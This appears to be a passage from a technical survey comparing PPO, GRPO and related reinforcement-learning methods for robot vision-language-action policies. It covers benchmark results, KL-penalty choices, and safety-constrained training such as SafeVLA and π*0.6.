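Chen, Liu and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Both models first imitated a few demonstrations, and the reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The table gives success rates in percent.

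| Model and training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, imitation only | 65.3 | 64.4 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 57.6 |
| π0, GRPO | 97.8 | 97.8 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 90.0 |
| π0, PPO | 98.4 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 90.2 | 96.0 |
| π0.5, imitation only | 84.6 | 95.4 | 84.6 | 43.9 | 77.1 |
| π0.5, GRPO | 97.4 | 99.8 | 91.2 | 77.6 | 91.5 |
| π0.5, PPO | 99.6 | 100 | 98.8 | 93.0 | 97.9 |

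GRPO works here, coming within about two points of PPO on Spatial and Object. The gap was 8 to 15 points on Goal and Long, where episodes ran for up to 320 and 480 steps, compared with up to 240 on Spatial. That fits the idea that sharing one advantage among all actions hurts more in longer tasks. The published settings are for PPO, so it is hard to judge how well the team tuned GRPO.

Zang and colleagues repeated the comparison in ManiSkill with OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, a variant that outputs blocks of actions. They also tested unfamiliar scenes, objects and starting positions.

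| Model and training | Training tasks | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, before | 53.9 | 39.1 |
| OpenVLA, GRPO | 84.4 | 75.2 |
| OpenVLA, PPO | 96.1 | 81.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, before | 28.1 | 18.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, GRPO | 94.1 | 60.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, PPO | 97.7 | 77.1 |

On OpenVLA, PPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, which may explain some of the 12-point gap on the training tasks. On OpenVLA-OFT, the learning rates were equal and the gap on the training tasks was under 4 points, but PPO led by 16 points in unfamiliar conditions.

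The methods also collected episodes differently. PPO started a new episode as soon as the robot succeeded, while GRPO ran each episode to a fixed length. Restarting on success by itself improved PPO's results. Both methods used the same number of simulated steps per round, but more of PPO's steps were useful.

GRPO still did much better than in the first study. Zang and colleagues ran 256 episodes per round in groups of eight, so each round covered 32 starting states. This suggests that the earlier failure had more to do with how the groups were formed than with GRPO being unworkable on robots. PPO kept its lead in the better setup, but the three papers are not fully independent evidence, because Chao Yu and Yu Wang of Tsinghua University co-wrote all of them.

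### Credit for single actions

In both later studies, PPO used the critic for more than a baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues had found that text worked best with λ = 1, which leaves the critic's intermediate predictions out of the advantage. The robot studies set λ to 0.95 and discounted future rewards by 1% per step. With these settings, a change in the critic's prediction 11 steps after an action counts about half as much as one right after it. When a robot drops a cup, most of the blame therefore falls on the last dozen or so actions.

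When a policy outputs a block of actions at once, the critic can predict one value for the block or one for each action. On OpenVLA-OFT, with blocks of eight, Zang and colleagues found that separate values gave higher success rates in both ManiSkill and LIBERO. Part of that advantage came from discounting. A discount factor of 0.99 per action makes a success 80 actions away worth 0.45, while 0.99 per block makes it worth 0.90, which gives the policy less incentive to finish quickly. When the team lowered the factor to 0.904 per block, a single value did about as well as separate ones. Their formula for converting the factor would raise it to 0.999, but the exact equivalent for eight actions is 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, which is close to what they used.

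Long blocks can cause other problems. Chen, Liu and colleagues trained π0 with blocks of 10 and 20 actions. The longer blocks gave a slightly better policy before reinforcement learning (73% against 71%) but a worse one after 100 training steps (89% against 96%). They also made the critic's predictions less accurate. With longer blocks, the robot reacts to new images less often, and it is harder to work out which action caused a success.

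### What GRPO needs to stay stable

Besides matching the starting states, Zang and colleagues changed GRPO to ignore actions taken after the robot had completed its task. If a robot succeeds at step 40 of an 80-step episode, ordinary GRPO also reinforces the last 40 actions, which didn't contribute to the success. They then divided each episode's loss by the number of steps left after this cut, so that long episodes didn't dominate the update. Both changes helped on LIBERO's Goal tasks but made no clear difference in ManiSkill.

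They also discarded groups in which every attempt had the same result, as DAPO does for text. Without this filter, OpenVLA's training in ManiSkill collapsed around step 400. The filter mattered much less for OpenVLA-OFT.

Groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails are common when a task is very easy or very hard. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, all eight attempts succeed in 43% of groups. If it succeeds 98% of the time, they all succeed in 85% of groups. Each of these groups wastes a few generated answers in text training, but whole episodes on a robot.

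With these changes, GRPO trained a single OpenVLA-OFT model on 130 LIBERO tasks and raised its average success rate from 42% to 98%, using 4,096 episodes per round. A group baseline can therefore be enough for a large set of tasks, provided the simulator can supply that many episodes. Without a PPO run on the same 130 tasks, we can't tell whether a critic would have needed fewer.

### TGRPO, a group method that beat PPO

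Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *TGRPO*, report the opposite ranking. They trained OpenVLA separately on each of ten LIBERO tasks that involve putting a grocery item in a basket. Several identical copies of the environment ran in parallel, and the advantage combined two comparisons:

advantage = α₁ · S + α₂ · T

S compares the robot's reward at a time step with the other robots' rewards at the same step, and T compares total rewards for the episode. S is informative only if the reward changes during the episode, so the team had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a reward function for each task, with points for stages such as approaching the object.

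| Training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 86.4% |
| PPO | 86.6% |
| Step comparison only | 73.6% |
| Episode comparison only | 86.8% |
| Both (TGRPO) | 91.0% |

The episode comparison alone, which is close to ordinary GRPO, barely improved on imitation. The step comparison alone made the policy worse, and on one task success fell from 74% to 18%. Although the robots start in the same state, by step 50 one may be holding the carton while another is still reaching for it. Their rewards at that step are weak evidence of which action was better, and S leaves out what happens afterwards.

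TGRPO's 4.4-point lead over PPO is doubtful. Chen, Niu and colleagues tuned α₁ and α₂ for each task and reported the best of several TGRPO runs. Each score came from 50 test episodes, which gives a standard error of about 4 points at a 90% success rate. Choosing the best of three equally good runs would add 3 to 4 points by luck alone, which is most of the lead.

PPO's learning rate was also 10 to 1,000 times lower than TGRPO's, because higher rates made its gradients explode. This PPO implementation hardly changed the starting policy, whereas PPO elsewhere raised π0's success rate on the same group of tasks from 64% to 99%. A working implementation might well have beaten TGRPO.

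TGRPO is better evidence that a detailed reward can partly replace a critic. Its staged reward measures progress during an episode, which a critic would otherwise have to learn to do. But someone has to write and check a reward for each task, and the simulator has to provide every object's position. *PAPO-VLA (2026)* keeps GRPO but tries to assign credit more precisely by giving more weight to the planning actions that matter most for success.

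### When a group baseline is enough

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of whether to use a critic depends on task length and the number of episodes per update. They trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure called HalfCheetah run, and gave the reward only at the end of each episode. This table compares GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation, with PPO set to rely moderately on the critic's predictions.

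| Task | 5 actions | 25 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | GRPO ahead from 4 episodes | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | GRPO ahead from 16 episodes | Level from 16,384 | PPO ahead even at 65,536 |

The pattern suggests that longer and more complex tasks make the gradient noisier, so GRPO needs more episodes to average out the noise. This is a simpler explanation than non-stationary dynamics. The critic can also hurt performance, as on the 200-action HalfCheetah task, where PPO lost its lead at batches of 256 episodes or more when it relied heavily on the critic's predictions. Larger batches reduce noise but not the critic's errors. These networks are far smaller than a VLA and had no pretraining, so the batch sizes don't carry over to VLAs, but the trend matches the LIBERO results.

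*EVPO (2026)*, a method for language models, treats PPO and GRPO as opposite extremes, with PPO relying fully on the critic and GRPO not at all. It argues that neither extreme suits a whole training run. This is consistent with the dip in performance that robot policies show while their critics are still learning.

A group baseline is reasonable for robots when a simulator can restart each task exactly, episodes are short or the policy acts in blocks, and each round includes hundreds or thousands of attempts with mixed results. GRPO on the 130 LIBERO tasks met most of these conditions. The first GRPO version that Liu and colleagues tested did not, because its group average was taken over attempts at different problems. On long tasks, saving memory is also a weak reason to leave out the critic, since a critic that shares the policy's network needs little extra.

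The case for GRPO is even weaker on real robots. If an episode takes a minute including the reset, a single training round of 4,096 episodes would take 68 hours of robot time, and the episodes in each group would have to start from matching conditions. PPO doesn't need matching starts, but it is also slow. The π0 runs on LIBERO used at least 512 episodes per round, which would take more than eight hours at the same pace. Chen, Liu and colleagues say they still train in simulation because of this low sample efficiency.

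## Robot policies: KL penalty dropped, explicit safety constraints added

Most robot policies start by imitating human demonstrations, which show both how to move and what to achieve. Reinforcement learning then usually rewards only the result. A KL penalty towards the imitation-trained policy would keep the robot's movements close to the demonstrated ones, but some teams leave it out and rely mainly on the fact that reinforcement learning starts from that policy.

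### SimpleVLA-RL and the reason it borrowed

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA-OFT with GRPO in simulation, using a reward of 1 if the robot completed its task and 0 otherwise. They removed the KL penalty "following DAPO", a system for mathematical reasoning. They wrote that training without a reference policy is faster and uses less memory, and that the penalty could limit exploration of new behaviours.

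Their September 2025 report doesn't test this choice. Its ablations cover three other changes: discarding groups in which every attempt has the same result, raising the upper clipping limit, and sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely actions more common. Each change raised success on LIBERO's Long tasks by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points.

DAPO's argument only partly applies to robots. A simulator can check where an object ended up as reliably as a program can check an integer, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. But unlike a model that reaches a correct mathematics answer through strange working, a robot can break something on the way to a correct final state. The exploration argument is as weak as it was for Geo-Align, because the variety here comes from the sampling temperature.

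The success rates, in percent, rose on every benchmark:

| Test | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, all demonstrations | 91.0 | 99.1 |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9 | 96.9 |
| RoboTwin 1.0 (two-armed tasks) | 39.8 | 70.4 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (two-armed tasks) | 38.3 | 68.8 |
| Real robot, trained only in simulation | 17.5 | 38.5 |

The policy also seems to have kept skills that the reward didn't cover. Li and colleagues trained on nine tasks from a LIBERO suite and tested on the tenth. Success on the held-out task rose in all nine such tests, whereas further imitation training on the other tasks often reduced it to zero. This is useful evidence about forgetting, but the held-out tasks came from the same suites as the training tasks, and no run included a KL penalty for comparison.

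The demonstrations still mattered because they shaped the policy that reinforcement learning started from. On five RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, a policy with no demonstrations of the task never succeeded, so every attempt received zero reward and the policy learned nothing. Reinforcement learning raised success from 7% to 25% with 100 demonstrations per task, and from 28% to 50% with 1,000.

### Tests of the penalty on other systems

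Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, tested a KL penalty on OpenVLA, using PPO on the pick-and-place tasks from *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* The penalty's reference was a policy trained to imitate 2,000 demonstrations. Another version of PPO replaced the KL penalty with ordinary imitation training on the same demonstrations. The penalty and the imitation term both faded to zero between 100,000 and 300,000 steps. The table gives success rates in percent.

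| Training | Steps | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 82 | 62 |
| PPO | 1 million | 75 | 64 |
| PPO, starting from the imitation policy | 1 million | 87 | 69 |
| PPO with imitation training | 1 million | 91 | 74 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 1 million | 93 | 77 |
| PPO | 2 million | 92 | 77 |

With the penalty, PPO needed half as many steps to reach its usual final level. This counts against the idea that a reference policy necessarily hinders a robot's learning. But training began from a weaker policy than the reference, so the penalty pulled the robot towards better behaviour, whereas in RLHF it keeps the model close to its starting policy. Poyarkov and colleagues didn't test the usual arrangement, in which training starts from the imitation policy and the penalty limits drift from it.

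Poyarkov and colleagues' results for different penalty strengths are harder to interpret. Success in familiar conditions was 93% at a β of 0.6, 82% at 0.3 and 68% at 0.1. The last figure is below plain PPO's 75%, although a very weak penalty should have almost no effect. They ran only one or two training seeds per setting, so chance may explain part of the pattern. Keeping β at 0.6 throughout gave 86%, which suggests the penalty helps most early in training.

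*MAGNIFIED* (2026) reports a more conventional ablation on a multimodal language model that plans vehicle paths. Removing the KL penalty made the planned paths worse and less like the recorded ones. A weight of 0.1 worked best. With stronger penalties or no penalty, more paths overlapped other objects or left the road.

VPT, a model from 2022, learned to play Minecraft from videos of people playing. Poyarkov and colleagues report that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty made progress at first and then collapsed, which VPT's developers attributed to forgetting. A policy can lose a skill before it reaches the stage where the reward depends on it. SimpleVLA-RL ran less risk of such forgetting because its policies could already complete their tasks some of the time, so the reward covered all the skills those tasks needed.

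Other teams keep the KL penalty, but they test that choice as little as SimpleVLA-RL tested dropping it. *VLN-R1* (2025), a paper on robot navigation, keeps the penalty to avoid "reward-hacking and unnatural responses", a reason that comes from work on text models.

### Pushing instead of grasping

In one RoboTwin 2.0 task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, it grasps the can, carries it and puts it down. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to push the can into place instead. It made the same change in a task where it had to place one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", for a push-driven shortcut, and compare it to new reasoning patterns that appeared in DeepSeek-R1.

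It is reasonable to call pushing the can a discovery. The can does end up beside the pot, so the policy hasn't exploited a scoring error. Success on the can task rose from 28% to 61%, and pushing avoids the risk of a failed grasp.

A KL penalty would not necessarily have prevented the switch from grasping to pushing. Suppose the policy makes a single choice between the two, and the reference policy pushes once in 1,000 attempts. If both methods succeed equally often, they earn the same reward, and the best policy under the penalty still pushes once in 1,000 attempts. If pushing succeeds 90% of the time and grasping 60%, the odds of pushing rise by a factor of exp(0.3/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. At a β of 0.1 the policy pushes 2% of the time, and at 0.04 it pushes 64% of the time. A moderate penalty can therefore allow a new movement that works much better while discouraging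 one that works no better.

Pushing may be unsafe in ways that a success score doesn't measure. Sliding a sealed can across an empty table is harmless, but sliding an open one might spill it, and a heavy object could knock others over. People may lift objects for reasons that the reward leaves out. Li and colleagues show pictures of the pushing but don't say how often it happened. They also didn't measure collisions, contact forces or damage, so their results don't show whether the new movement was as safe as the old one.

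### SafeVLA: a limit on expected cost

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, measure safety separately from success. Their simulated robot finds and picks up objects in homes, and each safety violation adds 1 to its cost. They list five kinds:

- getting stuck or colliding in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see
- disturbing fragile objects near the target
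- knocking down something precariously placed
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

Training then solves a constrained problem:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

Here J_R is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost per episode, and b the limit. The method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The policy maximises J_R − λ · J_C, and after each round λ changes as follows:

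new λ = λ + α · (J_C − b), but never below zero

The step size α is 0.035, and λ starts at 0.001. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, an earlier method that trains for success alone. On the object-finding task, FLaRe's cost was 11.60, so the limit is 2.32. If the first round also has an average cost of 11.60, then

new λ = 0.001 + 0.035 · (11.60 − 2.32) = 0.326

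The policy update weights each action by (A_R − λ · A_C)/(1 + λ), where A_R and A_C are the action's advantages for reward and cost. A shortcut through a cluttered corner might have a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2. This one change in λ lowers its weight from 0.997 to 0.26. If the average cost stays at 11.60 for another round, λ rises to 0.651 and the weight becomes −0.18, so training starts to discourage the shortcut. Once the cost falls below the limit, λ falls and the reward counts for more again.

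The table shows success rates in percent and average safety costs per episode. All four policies start from the same model, shown in the first row.

| Training | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0 | 13.50 | 86.0 | 10.29 | 14.0 | 13.97 |
| Success only (FLaRe) | 82.2 | 12.36 | 91.2 | 7.08 | 60.5 | 43.36 |
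| Cost subtracted from reward | 75.0 | 4.76 | 91.8 | 7.50 | 45.0 | 18.19 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5 | 1.85 | 92.8 | 0.37 | 63.7 | 8.08 |

SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks was 84% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rates were slightly higher. In a separate test, the adjustable multiplier led to a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the cost limit.

Training for success alone tripled the safety cost on the fetching task, perhaps partly because the robot got further and handled more objects. Success can't explain the increase in a test with impossible tasks, where the average cost was 14.6 for the imitation policy, 71.7 for FLaRe and 2.2 for SafeVLA. FLaRe's robot kept colliding with things while making no progress. This is the best evidence here that a success reward can make a robot's movements more dangerous than those it learned by imitation.

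A KL penalty towards the imitation policy would not have been enough to prevent the collisions, because that policy's safety cost on the finding task was almost six times the limit. Staying close to it would have preserved many of them, just as a KL penalty preserves unsafe content in an image generator. SafeVLA's published loss keeps PPO's clipping but has no KL term.

### What the constraint and the penalty each miss

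A safety constraint covers only the harms its cost function measures. If a robot scratches a table by pushing a can across it, and scratches aren't on the list of violations, the scratch adds no cost, however large λ becomes.

A KL penalty covers every kind of change, including ones nobody thought to list, but its size depends on how improbable a behavior is under the reference policy, not how harmful it is. If the reference policy pushes once in 1,000 attempts, always pushing adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the divergence. An equally rare but harmless change, such as always reaching from the left, adds the same amount. Always making a reckless movement that the reference already makes one time in five adds only 1.6 nats.

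Zhang and colleagues tested whether SafeVLA also reduces violations outside its list. GPT-4 examined recorded behaviour and suggested five new categories. The cost fell in all of them, and for erratic movement, such as spinning on the spot, it was 0.24 compared with FLaRe's 5.36. However, the original list already caught more than 95% of the incidents in each new category, so the test is weak evidence about harms the list misses.

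The limit also applies to the sum of all five costs, so a policy can meet it while getting worse in one category. Compared with FLaRe, SafeVLA cut the cost of corner incidents from 7.79 to 0.54, but the cost of touching dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. That increase is small enough to be chance, but a touch on a hot stove counts the same as a bump against a door. Zhang and colleagues plan to weight violations by severity in later work. The substantial reductions they report in every category hold only in comparison with the imitation policy.

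Training also has to include the hazards. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method to train the policy in simple one-room scenes without hazards, its safety cost was 5.01 instead of 1.85, and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

Even a well-chosen limit on average cost permits some violations, and a cost of 8.08 remained on the fetching task. *VLSA* (2025) objects that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft goal, and instead adds a layer that enforces constraints while the robot is running. Tayal and Nambi's *ShieldVLA* (2026) keeps safety in training but stops trading it against reward. Its policy pursues reward where a critic predicts that it can stay safe, and focuses on recovering when near danger. Across five benchmarks, its cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, and its success rate was 13 points higher. *ShieldVLA* also replaces hand-labelled costs with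 safety scores from a vision-language model. The model can cover more hazards, but it could make mistakes that a policy learns to exploit.

### π∗0.6: staying near the data without a KL term

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence trained a VLA on real robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Each round has four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task while people label successes and failures, and sometimes take over to correct it.
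2. A critic learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The critic's predictions give each action an advantage. Actions above a threshold get the label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
4. The policy learns to imitate all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the label is set to positive.

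The loss has no KL term, but imitation itself ties the policy to its data. By Bayes' rule, the policy that step 4 aims for is

π(action | positive) = π_data(action) · P(positive | action) / P(positive)

where π_data gives the probability of each action in the data. Suppose 30% of the actions taken in some situation have a positive label. Each of them becomes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely, and the others disappear. The divergence from the data is then log 3.3, or 1.2 nats per action. An action can't gain more than this in one round, however high its advantage, and one that nobody tried gains nothing. A trained network only approximates this, but the bound doesn't depend on tuning β.

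The data serves as the reference policy, and it changes as the robot adds its own attempts to the demonstrations. In each round, Amin and colleagues restart from the pretrained model instead of continuing from the latest policy. They found this helped prevent drift over several rounds, though they think continuing might also work.

Learning from the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour on the espresso and varied laundry tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. The policy also unlearned a specific error while staying near the data. The earlier policy often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down, and two rounds of 600 attempts raised success on that shirt to 97%.

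A policy trained with PPO on the same data completed far fewer laundry tasks per hour, and training was stable only with a very tight limit on each update. This is weak evidence about KL penalties, because much of the data came from people and older policies, and PPO is designed for fresh samples. It may help explain why labelled imitation suits real robots, where every attempt takes time and training has to reuse old attempts. *VLAW* (2026) also trains real robots by weighted imitation, and derives its loss as an approximation to maximizing reward with a KL penalty.

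Human judgement also makes the reward broader than SimpleVLA-RL's. An espresso attempt fails if the robot spills coffee or drops the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the grounds, so success depends partly on how the robot moves. But the robot discovers new solutions more slowly. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that it finds them only through randomness in its own actions or human intervention, so it would learn to push a can only after it or a person had tried pushing one.
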